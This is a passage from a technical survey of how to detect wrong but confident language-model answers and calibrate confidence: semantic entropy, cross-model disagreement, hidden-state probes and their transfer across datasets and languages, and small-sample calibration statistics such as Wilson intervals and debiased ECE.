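| Probe trained on labels from the other dataset | 0.749 | 0.886 |
| Probe trained on labels from the same dataset | 0.807 | 0.909 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance on self-consistent errors, largely because the researchers selected those errors for not varying, while some of the correct answers did vary. The other rows are more informative because nothing in the selection forced token probability or the probes to fail.

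### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) studied only questions the model can answer correctly. The researchers put three solved examples before each question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions, took the model's most likely answer and sampled five more. They treated the right answer as known if the model consistently gave it word for word.

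They then put the known questions into two new settings. In the Child setting, the user describes a hard school project and asks for help with the tricky parts. In the Alice-Bob setting, the prompt describes two students who need only 50% to pass a difficult test, and it contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Both prompts led to some wrong answers, though neither contains an instruction to give one.

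The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. Using equal numbers of errors and correct answers, they chose the threshold for each measure that minimised the number of errors classed as certain plus the number of correct answers classed as uncertain. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still classed as certain. Choosing this threshold requires labels, so a builder without them would probably do worse.

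What counts as "certain" here depends on the threshold. One example from a base model had a first-token probability of only 0.31, which few tools would classify as high confidence. The results for instruction-tuned models are more worrying. About 20% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors in the Child setting had a probability of 0.9 or higher. In one case, the model answered with a probability of 0.99 that J.K. Rowling was the publisher of a Harry Potter book.

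To test whether these errors were just noise, Simhi and colleagues measured how much the certain errors in the two settings overlapped. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one set. If each setting had 200 certain errors and 88 were shared, the similarity would be 88/312 = 28%. When certainty was measured by token probability, the similarity ranged from 18% to 36% across models and datasets, compared with 3% to 13% for same-sized random subsets of errors.

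This shows that the errors recur, but not that high-certainty errors are a distinct kind. The least certain errors also recurred, with a similarity of 10% to 29%. For the base models, that was only 3 to 10 percentage points below the similarity of the most certain errors. The gap was larger for most instruction-tuned models.

### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), sorts errors into four groups according to whether the model knows the answer and whether it is certain. It uses the same knowledge test, which splits the questions clearly, since fewer than 6% had between one and five correct answers out of six.

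To check this distinction, the researchers used steering, which changes a model's activations while it answers. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should mainly help when the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors where the model knew the answer and 5% to 7% where it didn't. This supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained.

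The new prompts included ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Depending on the model, dataset and prompt, they produced errors on 3% to 14% of the questions whose answers the model knew. With ordinary prompts, the model was certain in 9% to 43% of such errors. For the base Mistral model, multiplying the two rates gives roughly 9 certain errors per 1,000 questions it knew the answer to on TriviaQA, and 36 on Natural Questions. The certainty measurements don't cover questions whose answers the model didn't know, so they don't show how often a model confidently repeats a falsehood it has learned.

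Some of the errors may also be correct answers that differ from the reference. In one example from the earlier study, Gemma changes its answer about who played the mother in *Lost in Space* from June Lockhart to Molly Parker. Both actresses played her, in different versions of the series. Researchers checked 40 supposed errors by hand for the HACK study and found only one that was essentially correct, so the problem is probably small.

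### Rephrasing the question

A builder can ask the same question in different words and treat a changed answer as a warning. In the HACK study, errors on known answers had a Jaccard similarity of 0.29 to 0.47 between groups of prompts. If two prompts cause equal numbers of errors and the similarity is J, they share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their errors. This gives 45% to 64%, so one rephrasing would reveal the other 36% to 55%, or roughly half.

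The best rephrasing may be the bare question, without the user's background story. The model made all of these errors on questions it answered correctly when the researchers asked them directly after three solved examples. A tool could therefore remove the background, ask the question again and compare the answers. Nobody has shown how well this works on real prompts, where the background often contains facts needed for the answer. If the model has learned something false, it will probably give the same wrong answer to the bare question.

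### Asking a different model

A second model helps catch these errors if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

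Models with different brand names may be the same model. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. Builders can detect such a pair without labels, because the two models will give the same answer to nearly every question.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

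Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 40 questions, and they pick the same wrong option on about 13 of those. Both are right on 640, so when they agree, they are wrong on only about 13 of 653 questions, or 2%.

Now suppose both models tend to get the same questions wrong, so that both are wrong on 120 questions and pick the same wrong option on 60% of those.

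| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Same wrong answer | 13 | 72 |
| Accuracy when the models agree | 98% | 91% |
| First model's errors that the second exposes | 187 of 200 | 128 of 200 |

Agreement still raises confidence above the first model's 80% accuracy, but more than a third of that model's errors go undetected. If the match rate were 87%, as in the Colombian benchmark, accuracy when the models agree would fall to 87%.

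Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, combine both kinds of overlap in one number. They take the cases where at least one model is wrong and compute the share in which both give the same wrong answer. In the example, this is 72/280 = 0.257. The value expected by chance is

[p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)] × h,

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and h is how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. With h = 0.6, chance gives 0.067. The corrected score is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, (0.257 − 0.067)/(1 − 0.067) = 0.20.

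One study tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and looked for a way to choose pairs that share fewer errors. It compared the models' writing with a compression program, which can shorten two texts more when they have patterns in common. After a correction for the characters used, the average shared-error score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the meanings of the models' answers to open-ended prompts did not help, with corresponding scores of 0.141 and 0.139. The compression test needs no labels, but the relationship between similar writing and shared errors was modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts.

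Other studies found much less overlap. In experiments by Tan, Sun and colleagues, Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. This count is stricter, because the second model has to give the same wrong answer in every sample, and the questions were open-ended, which allows many more wrong answers than a list with one tempting wrong option. In the HACK study, errors on questions whose answers both models knew had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.09 to 0.16 between models. By the formula above, a second model would repeat the failure on about 17% to 28% of these questions, compared with roughly half for the same model after rephrasing. A second model therefore looks most useful against errors caused by the prompt, and is less dependable against misconceptions that several models have learned from similar data.

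### Turning disagreement into a score

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with those of other models of similar size. If the model's answers have an average similarity of 1.0 to each other but 0.4 to the other models' answers, its internal uncertainty is 0 and the disagreement between models adds 0.6. The total uncertainty is 1 minus the similarity between models, which here is also 0.6.

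They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers with the least internal variation, the models disagreed clearly more on wrong answers than on right ones. The total, using two samples from each of the five models, also ranked answers better than internal variation did using ten samples from one model. They did not test whether the models knew the answers. One weakness is that a strong model's correct answer will look doubtful if the weaker models it is compared with are wrong.

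*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) scores an answer without generating extra answers. A second model processes the question and answer once, and the score is that model's perplexity on the answer, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, while one with a probability of 0.02 has a perplexity of 50.

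On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the answering model's own token probabilities. The second model didn't have to be larger. On TriviaQA, however, the answering model's own perplexity sometimes did better. For Llama-3-8B's answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.772 when Qwen2.5-7B checked them. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters.

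Neither disagreement score is a probability. BASC's isotonic step could rescale them without labels if B recorded whether the second model gives the same answer as the first, instead of whether the first model repeats itself. The resulting confidence would be calibrated to agreement between the models, so it would still be too high when both models make the same error. Shared errors also distort accuracy estimates when a model grades answers without a reference. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they mark shared mistakes as correct.

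### Retrieving evidence

Retrieved documents can correct a falsehood that every available model has learned, because their information comes from outside the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding answers in retrieved documents, not from consensus among models.

In the nearest measurement, Kossen and colleagues' passage experiment, Llama-2-7B still got 22% of the trivia questions wrong when the passage it was given contained the answer. Real retrieval would probably do worse, because the search may return the wrong document or one that repeats the misconception. A builder can compare the model's answers with and without the retrieved documents and send any that change to a person, along with the passage.

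### Reading hidden states

A probe trained to predict agreement should give high confidence to any answer the model repeats, so it will not detect repeated errors. The probes in the table of AUROCs were trained on correctness labels instead, and they separated self-consistent errors from right answers fairly well. The hidden states therefore contain information about errors that agreement between answers does not provide.

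That sign can also come from a different model's hidden states. Tan, Sun and colleagues ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on its hidden states, and took a weighted average of that probe's score and the score from the answering model's probe. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.807 to 0.864. For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, a probe on its own hidden states reached 0.825, and a probe on the hidden states of a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, reached 0.813. When Qwen2.5-72B was the second model, the best weighting gave the answering model's probe zero weight.

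In the HACK study, probes trained on errors from one group of prompts detected errors from the others almost as well, with a difference of less than 5 percentage points. They also caught more of the errors the model made with certainty than methods based on certainty or on special prompts did. Adding more examples of these errors to the training data improved their detection further. Changing the dataset hurt detection more than changing the prompt. When Tan, Sun and colleagues trained a probe on trivia and tested it on science, or the reverse, the average AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.807 to 0.749. Adding the second model's hidden states raised it to 0.828.

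## Using a probe trained on labels from another task

A team without labels for its own questions can train a correctness probe on another task that has them, such as public trivia. The labelled task is called the source, and the unlabelled one is called the target.

### Building the probe

The builder has the model answer at least several hundred source questions in the same format the tool will use. The builder then marks each answer right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference answer or asking another language model to judge it. For each answer, the builder stores features such as the hidden state at the last token, and standardises each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The builder trains a logistic regression to predict the marks from these features, then fits Platt scaling or isotonic regression on source answers kept out of training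 to calibrate the probe's scores.

On the target task, the tool computes the same features for each new answer and applies the stored means, weights and recalibration function, all of which come from the source task.

### What must stay the same

A probe's ranking carries over to the target task only if answers with higher scores are still correct more often. For its calibration to carry over as well, the accuracy at each confidence level must be the same on the target task as on the training task.

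A change in overall accuracy can destroy calibration without affecting the ranking. Suppose recalibration on the source has given the 1,000-question example tool confidences of 0.88, 0.70 and 0.45, which are exactly right there. Accuracy on the source is 0.74. The target is harder, with an accuracy of 0.50, but correct answers still get the same mix of scores as before, and so do incorrect ones. The AUROC therefore stays at 0.72. The true probability at each score changes, however, according to

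target odds = source odds × [π_T/(1 − π_T)] / [π_S/(1 − π_S)],

where the odds are p/(1 − p), and π_S and π_T are the accuracies on the source and target. Here the odds shrink to 35% of their former value. Answers at 0.88, 0.70 and 0.45 are now correct 72%, 45% and 22% of the time, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.21.

This kind of change is called label shift or prior shift. The formula can also correct the confidences, but only if the builder knows the target accuracy.

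Under covariate shift, the mix of questions or features changes, but answers with the same features remain equally likely to be correct. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines models that grade other models' answers, notes that reweighting the source examples can correct for covariate shift if the source covers everything in the target. Public trivia may contain nothing like a liability clause, and then no weighting will help. The link between features and correctness may also change, in which case even the probe's ranking of answers can fail.

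*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) provides an extreme example. Its probe estimates whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question, so its labels concern the evidence, not the correctness of an answer. The ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data but 0.81 on an external benchmark. On that benchmark, only 14% of the probe's decisions were right with the original threshold, compared with 87% with a threshold chosen using the benchmark's labels. The two figures add up to about 100%, as they would if the two thresholds put nearly every case in opposite classes. The 87% is therefore poor evidence that the probe still ranked cases correctly.

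### Which features work on the training task

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 types of feature under the same conditions, using five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets: three of short factual questions, two of yes-or-no questions and two of multiple-choice questions. Each dataset supplied about 1,000 answers, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded answers to the short factual questions, and the researchers graded the rest by comparing them with the reference answers.

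The simplest features were raw hidden states, either from the last token or averaged over tokens and layers. Others came from the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens. The lookback ratio of a head is

A_prompt / (A_prompt + A_answer),

where A_prompt is the head's average attention weight on the prompt's tokens and A_answer is its average weight on the answer's tokens so far. If these are 0.003 and 0.001, the ratio is 0.75.

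Structured features compress the activations into fewer numbers. One set of features, called internal variance, has only three numbers: the entropy of the next-token probabilities and two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers. The first measure is 1 minus the length of the average of the layers' hidden states, each scaled to length 1. It is 0 when all the hidden states point the same way, and 0.29 for two hidden states at right angles.

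On the training task, simple features performed well compared with more complex ones. Linear probes had a mean AUROC of 0.828 with averaged hidden states and 0.824 with lookback ratios, compared with 0.756 with internal variance. The two chain-of-embedding scores, used as features, reached only 0.551 and 0.535. Small neural networks improved on linear probes for some weak features but helped little with strong ones, and they generally did worse on new tasks.

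The better features gave useful rankings with about 128 to 256 labelled answers, and more labels helped only modestly. Calibration was much weaker, even on the training task, where the ECE was 0.227 for averaged hidden states, 0.208 for lookback ratios and 0.154 for internal variance, the best of the 19 features. One likely reason is that the researchers used AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration, to decide when to stop training. The label-trained probes that Zollo and colleagues recalibrated had a much lower ECE, though on other models and questions, so it is worth reserving some source labels for recalibration.

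### Moving to another dataset

Srey and colleagues then tested probes on datasets other than the one that supplied the labels. The table gives mean AUROC. The first column averages over all five models and the other two cover only Qwen3-8B, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

| Feature | Training dataset | Another dataset, same question format | Different question format |
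|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged hidden state | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last-token hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |

A probe trained on one set of factual questions ranked answers to another set almost as well. When the question format changed, for example from factual questions to multiple choice, probes on raw hidden states lost most of their predictive value and probes on lookback ratios were close to chance. Probes on internal variance lost almost nothing, perhaps because a probe with three weights can learn few patterns specific to one dataset.

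In these averages, internal variance is the only structured feature that is clearly more robust, although Srey and colleagues conclude that structured features are more robust in general. The ten highest token probabilities did worse than averaged hidden states under both kinds of transfer. The ranking of the features changed substantially with Gemma-3-12B, so a builder can't assume that internal variance will be best for another model. Single-number features were especially unstable. Probes trained on different sources sometimes ranked the same target answers in nearly opposite orders because the sign of the one weight had changed.

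After transfer to new datasets, the features with the highest AUROC were not necessarily the best calibrated. Some compact features had a comparatively stable ECE.

The correctness probes of Kossen and colleagues and the easy-to-hard probes of Canavan and colleagues also transferred unevenly.

### Prompts and marking

The prompt affects a probe because it changes the text the features come from. Srey and colleagues compared direct answers, one sentence of reasoning and step-by-step reasoning on two multiple-choice datasets. Asking for reasoning did not lower the models' accuracy, but probes were generally worst at ranking answers after one sentence of reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning recovered part of the loss and occasionally beat direct answers. On competition mathematics, it improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probe's ranking. The researchers recommend direct answers as a default,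 but a tool that needs reasoning to answer correctly should keep it, and the source answers used to train its probe should include reasoning too.

The method of marking answers also matters. On 100 answers to science questions, a word-overlap measure called ROUGE-L agreed with a human marker 55% of the time, while Gemini agreed 94% of the time. On trivia, the figures were 85% and 98%. Probes trained on Gemini's marks had the highest AUROC. The researchers also treated Gemini's marks as the ground truth, which favours those probes, but Gemini's closer agreement with the human marker supports training on its marks too.

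### From short answers to long text

In a harder test, Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 short answers pooled from all seven datasets and applied them to long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. A language model split each text into factual claims, and the probes scored each claim. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on 256 labelled claims from one set of biographies. The table gives the mean AUROC on eight other sets of texts.

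| Method | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer probe, last-token hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Short-answer probe, internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Biography probe, internal variance | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
| Entropy of token probabilities, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

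The short-answer probe on internal variance could still rank claims to some extent, and it did about as well as the biography probe or better. But token entropy, which needs no labels and is one of the three numbers in internal variance, was at least as good on all three models. The best short-answer probe for each model also did not clearly beat the best untrained score. The 7,000 short-answer labels therefore helped very little with ranking claims in long texts.

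Adding labels from one subject mostly helped on that subject. When the number of biography labels for Qwen3-8B increased from 64 to 256, the hidden-state probe's AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.782 on biographies from the same set, but only from 0.581 to 0.620 on the eight other sets.

As with BASC, the probes can use a second model's activations instead, but the results depend on which model is chosen. When Qwen3-4B read the claims written by Qwen3-8B, an average of three short-answer probes reached 0.694, compared with 0.673 for the same combination on Qwen3-8B's own features. With Gemma as the reader, it reached only 0.623.

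These results cover ranking only. Calibration would be harder to transfer because accuracy varied widely. The share of claims marked correct ranged from 33% for Qwen3-8B's training biographies to 95% for Gemma's texts about books. For Qwen3-8B's other set of biographies, it was 67%. Part of the gap between the two sets of biographies may come from marking, because the judge had to find support for every detail of the training biographies in a reference document but had no documents for any of the other texts. A probe trained on strict marks will look underconfident to someone who marks leniently, so source and target must also share a definition of "correct".

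### Calibration on an easier task

Language models often act as judges that compare other models' outputs, and their verdicts need confidence estimates too. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on judges' hidden states to predict whether each verdict matched the known correct response or the human preference. They trained the probes to minimise the Brier score and tested them on two benchmarks not used in training, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table gives the ECE, averaged over six judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

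| Method | Correctness tasks used in training | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.042 | 0.085 | 0.129 |
| Stated confidence | 0.134 | 0.162 | 0.040 |

The probe transferred reasonably well to JudgeBench. On RewardBench, which is easier, the probe was underconfident, while the judges' stated confidence, which is usually too high, happened to be about right.

Radharapu and colleagues suggest that a cautious probe is desirable in medicine, law and finance, where accepting a wrong answer can do serious harm. But the probe's caution may just reflect RewardBench being easier than its training data. By the odds formula, the same probe would tend to be overconfident on tasks harder than its training data, so a builder can't rely on it to be cautious.

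### Transfer between languages

*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained probes on French answers and tested them on five other languages. The labels came from GPT-4.1, which agreed with native speakers on about 90% of a sample. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on translations of the same factual questions, with probes that use hidden states from the end of the answer.

| Language | Model accuracy | Probe AUROC | Probe ECE |
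|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Russian | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Polish | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| English | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Japanese | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

A probe trained on Japanese labels reached an AUROC of about 0.87 on Japanese, so the hidden states contained the information, but the French probe missed much of it. Kyriakou and colleagues tested every pairing of the six languages and concluded that ranking depends broadly on how closely related the languages are, while calibration depends more on how similar the model's accuracy is in the two languages. They attribute the ranking pattern to covariate shift and the calibration pattern to prior shift.

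The French results show that similar accuracy isn't enough for calibration to transfer. The model was equally accurate in French and Spanish, and the probe ranked its answers equally well, yet the ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.20. The hidden states may differ between the languages in a way that moves all the scores up or down together without changing their ranking.

On these questions, a baseline that always predicted the French accuracy had an average Brier score of 0.14, while the French probe scored between 0.15 and 0.24 in the five new languages. The probe's ranking was useful, but its outputs were worse than a constant guess when treated as probabilities. Reading the hidden state at the end of the question instead lowered the ECE to between 0.11 and 0.18, but weakened the ranking in most languages.

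### Following the computation across layers

In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's answer takes shape from layer to layer, instead of taking hidden states at fixed points. Each layer contains a sub-network, called an MLP, that adds a vector to the hidden state. The researchers computed features of these vectors, such as their relative size, whether each one continues in the direction of the previous one, and whether it points towards their final total. A linear probe combined these features with the probability of the chosen answer.

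The labels recorded whether the model's answer was wrong, and they came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the study doesn't test transfer. It measured selective prediction with AURC, the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible number of answers kept. If four answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.15. Moving the wrong answer to last place lowers it to 0.06.

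The probe had a lower AURC than the answer's probability alone in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest on questions about document summaries, where the AURC for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.303 to 0.101. On general exam questions, the AURC for Qwen2.5-14B fell only from 0.111 to 0.109.

Despite the paper's title, these results are about ranking. The probe's raw outputs are unlikely to be calibrated, because training gave wrong answers the same total weight as right ones. This pushes the outputs towards values that would fit a model with 50% accuracy.

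### Directions for ambiguity

Some questions are uncertain because they have more than one meaning. "Where is the bank?" could be about a financial institution or the side of a river. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) looked for this kind of uncertainty using pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and the other a clear rewrite. These labels don't depend on whether a model's answer is correct, so the same pairs can be used for any model.

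For each of four types of ambiguity, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the clear sentences from that of the ambiguous ones. Steering a model along these directions changed its judgements of ambiguity, more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. The effect was weak, and steering improved calibration only occasionally.

The paper's fine-tuning method, DART, trains the model on task data while penalising changes to its activations outside the ambiguity directions. DART improved calibration more consistently than steering or ordinary fine-tuning, with little effect on accuracy. But it can't replace a correctness probe, because the model may not know the answer to a perfectly clear question.

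### When hidden states and stated confidence disagree

A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from the accuracy a probe predicts from its hidden states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict the fraction of 50 sampled answers to each question that were correct. They trained another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on test questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

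Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are often nearly at right angles by chance, so this alone doesn't show that the two signals are unrelated. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found that these too were about as far apart as random sets.

The prompt also affected how closely the direction from low to high confidence aligned with the direction from low to high accuracy. Their cosine similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. Tools that use stated confidence may therefore work better if they request it in a separate call, though this result comes from a small base model.

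Miao and Ungar then recalibrated the accuracy probe's output with isotonic regression and steered each model until its stated confidence matched that output. On competition mathematics, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B. These figures compare confidence with the fraction of 50 answers to each question that were correct, so they measure how closely confidence matches the model's accuracy on a question rather than whether it predicts that a particular answer is right.

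The improved calibration comes from the probe trained on labels, and a decision-support tool could show the probe's recalibrated number without steering the model. Miao and Ungar also showed that a steering direction found on mathematics changes stated confidence on three other datasets. However, the right steering setting for each question still depends on an accuracy probe, whose calibration would need to be tested on any new task.

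## Checking calibration with a small labelled sample

The direct way to check whether a tool's confidences are calibrated on a new task is to have an expert mark some of its answers on that task. Experts often have time to mark only a few dozen or a few hundred answers, which is seldom enough to trace how accuracy varies with confidence. The standard calculation of expected calibration error (ECE) is also misleading on samples this small.

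### What 50 labels can show

Suppose an expert marks 50 randomly chosen answers from the group that the 1,000-question tool rated at 0.95, and 44 are correct. The estimated accuracy is 0.88, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 50) = 0.09.

The resulting range, 0.79 to 0.97, includes the stated 0.95. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so cutting it from 9 points to 3 takes nine times as many labels, or about 450. If only the 500 answers already in the group matter, and not the tool's answers to future questions, about 240 labels give the same margin.

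This formula relies on a normal approximation, which works badly in small samples. If 20 out of 20 answers are correct, it gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that Wilson intervals did well on small sets of right-or-wrong marks. For an observed accuracy p̂ from n labels, the 95% Wilson interval is

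[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval for 20 correct answers out of 20 runs from 0.84 to 1. For 44 out of 50, it runs from 0.76 to 0.94, which just excludes 0.95, but one more correct answer would have raised the upper end to 0.96. If the group's true accuracy is 0.88, only about 56% of samples of 50 would give an interval that excludes 0.95, so the check would often miss the overconfidence.

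### Why small samples inflate ECE

ECE averages the sizes of the gaps, so chance errors in different bins can't cancel. Take a perfectly calibrated predictor with confidences near 0.5, and sort its answers into ten bins with ten labels each. A bin will often have four or six correct answers instead of five, which looks like a gap of 0.1. The average gap over all possible outcomes is 0.12, so that is the ECE to expect, although the true value is zero. With m labels in a bin and a true accuracy of a, chance alone produces an average gap of about

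0.8 × √(a(1 − a)/m).

Even with 100 labels in each of the ten bins, the expected ECE is 0.04.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers in each sample and 15 bins of equal width. The standard calculation of calibration error consistently gave large values. This bias can also lead to choosing the wrong recalibration method. When the researchers used the standard calculation to choose a method for each of ten real classifiers, the choice matched that of a more careful reference estimate only three times.

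Published ECEs for language models have the same problem. Zollo and colleagues had 50 test answers per bin. At the Brier scores they report, even a perfectly calibrated method could have a measured ECE of about 0.04, so much of the 0.051 for their probe trained on labels may be sampling noise. Averaging over ten random splits doesn't help, because the noise inflates the ECE on every split.

Wide bins cause the opposite error, an underestimate, because gaps within a bin can cancel out. For example, half the answers in a bin might have a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.65, while the other half have a confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.75. Both averages are 0.70, so the bin shows no gap. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that averaging within bins can lower the calibration error but never raise it. For a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection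 of labelled photographs, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with narrower bins. They had 25,000 test labels, enough to use narrow bins.

They fix this by making the tool's output coarser. After fitting a function such as Platt scaling, they sort the outputs into bins and replace each output with its bin's average. The tool then gives only a few different confidences, like the three in the example, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out unnoticed within a bin.

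### Overall bias first, then the curve

With few labels, the best first test is whether the average of outcome minus confidence, over a random sample of all answers, differs from zero. For the example tool, the true average is −0.075, and about 230 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size. Detecting each group's gap just as reliably would take roughly 170 labels in the top group, 165 in the middle and 780 at the bottom, more than 1,100 in all. Overconfidence in one group can offset underconfidence in another, so a tool can pass the overall test and still be miscalibrated.

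If there are enough labels to look at the curve, two or three groups are usually better than ten. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. It also helps to subtract the gap that chance is expected to produce. For a group with confidence c, n labels and observed accuracy ŷ, the debiased estimate of the squared gap is

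(c − ŷ)² − ŷ(1 − ŷ)/(n − 1).

If 14 of 20 answers at a confidence of 0.80 are correct, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.011. Subtracting the correction gives a slightly negative result, which means that chance alone would typically produce a 10-point gap in a sample this small. To estimate the total squared error, the user averages the corrected values across groups, weighted by group size. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed grows only with the square root of the number of groups. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives an interval for the squared version of ECE. For ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) computes the gap expected by chance in each bin and subtracts it.

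Other estimators avoid choosing the number of bins in advance. A kernel estimator uses no bins. It estimates accuracy at each confidence from the labels of answers with similar confidence, giving the nearest ones the most weight, but the user still has to choose how wide a range of confidences counts as similar. The sweep method of Roelofs and colleagues adds bins until accuracy no longer rises steadily with confidence. It agreed with their reference estimate on seven of the ten classifiers. They found that the debiased estimator was more accurate for well-calibrated models and the sweep for miscalibrated ones, so the better choice depends on the calibration the user is trying to measure.

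*V-ECE* (2026) estimates miscalibration more cautiously. The user fits a recalibration function on some of the labels and measures how much it improves the Brier score on the rest. A function fitted to too few labels will improve the score less than the ideal function would, or even make it worse, so on average this method understates miscalibration.

### Choosing which answers to label

If the tool will act on its own only when confidence is above 0.9, errors in the top group matter most, so most of the labels should go there. With 150 labels, the builder might mark 100 answers from the top group and 25 from each of the others. The margin for the top group would be 6.4 points. A random sample would put 75 labels there on average, which gives a margin of 7.4 points.

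These labels no longer represent all the answers. Even if the labelled accuracy in each group matched the true accuracy, the plain average would be 0.78 instead of the correct 0.74. The builder can correct this by weighting each label by the number of answers it stands for: 500/100 = 5 in the top group, 300/25 = 12 in the middle and 200/25 = 8 at the bottom. This only works if the chance of choosing each answer is known, so it can't correct a sample of answers that users complained about.

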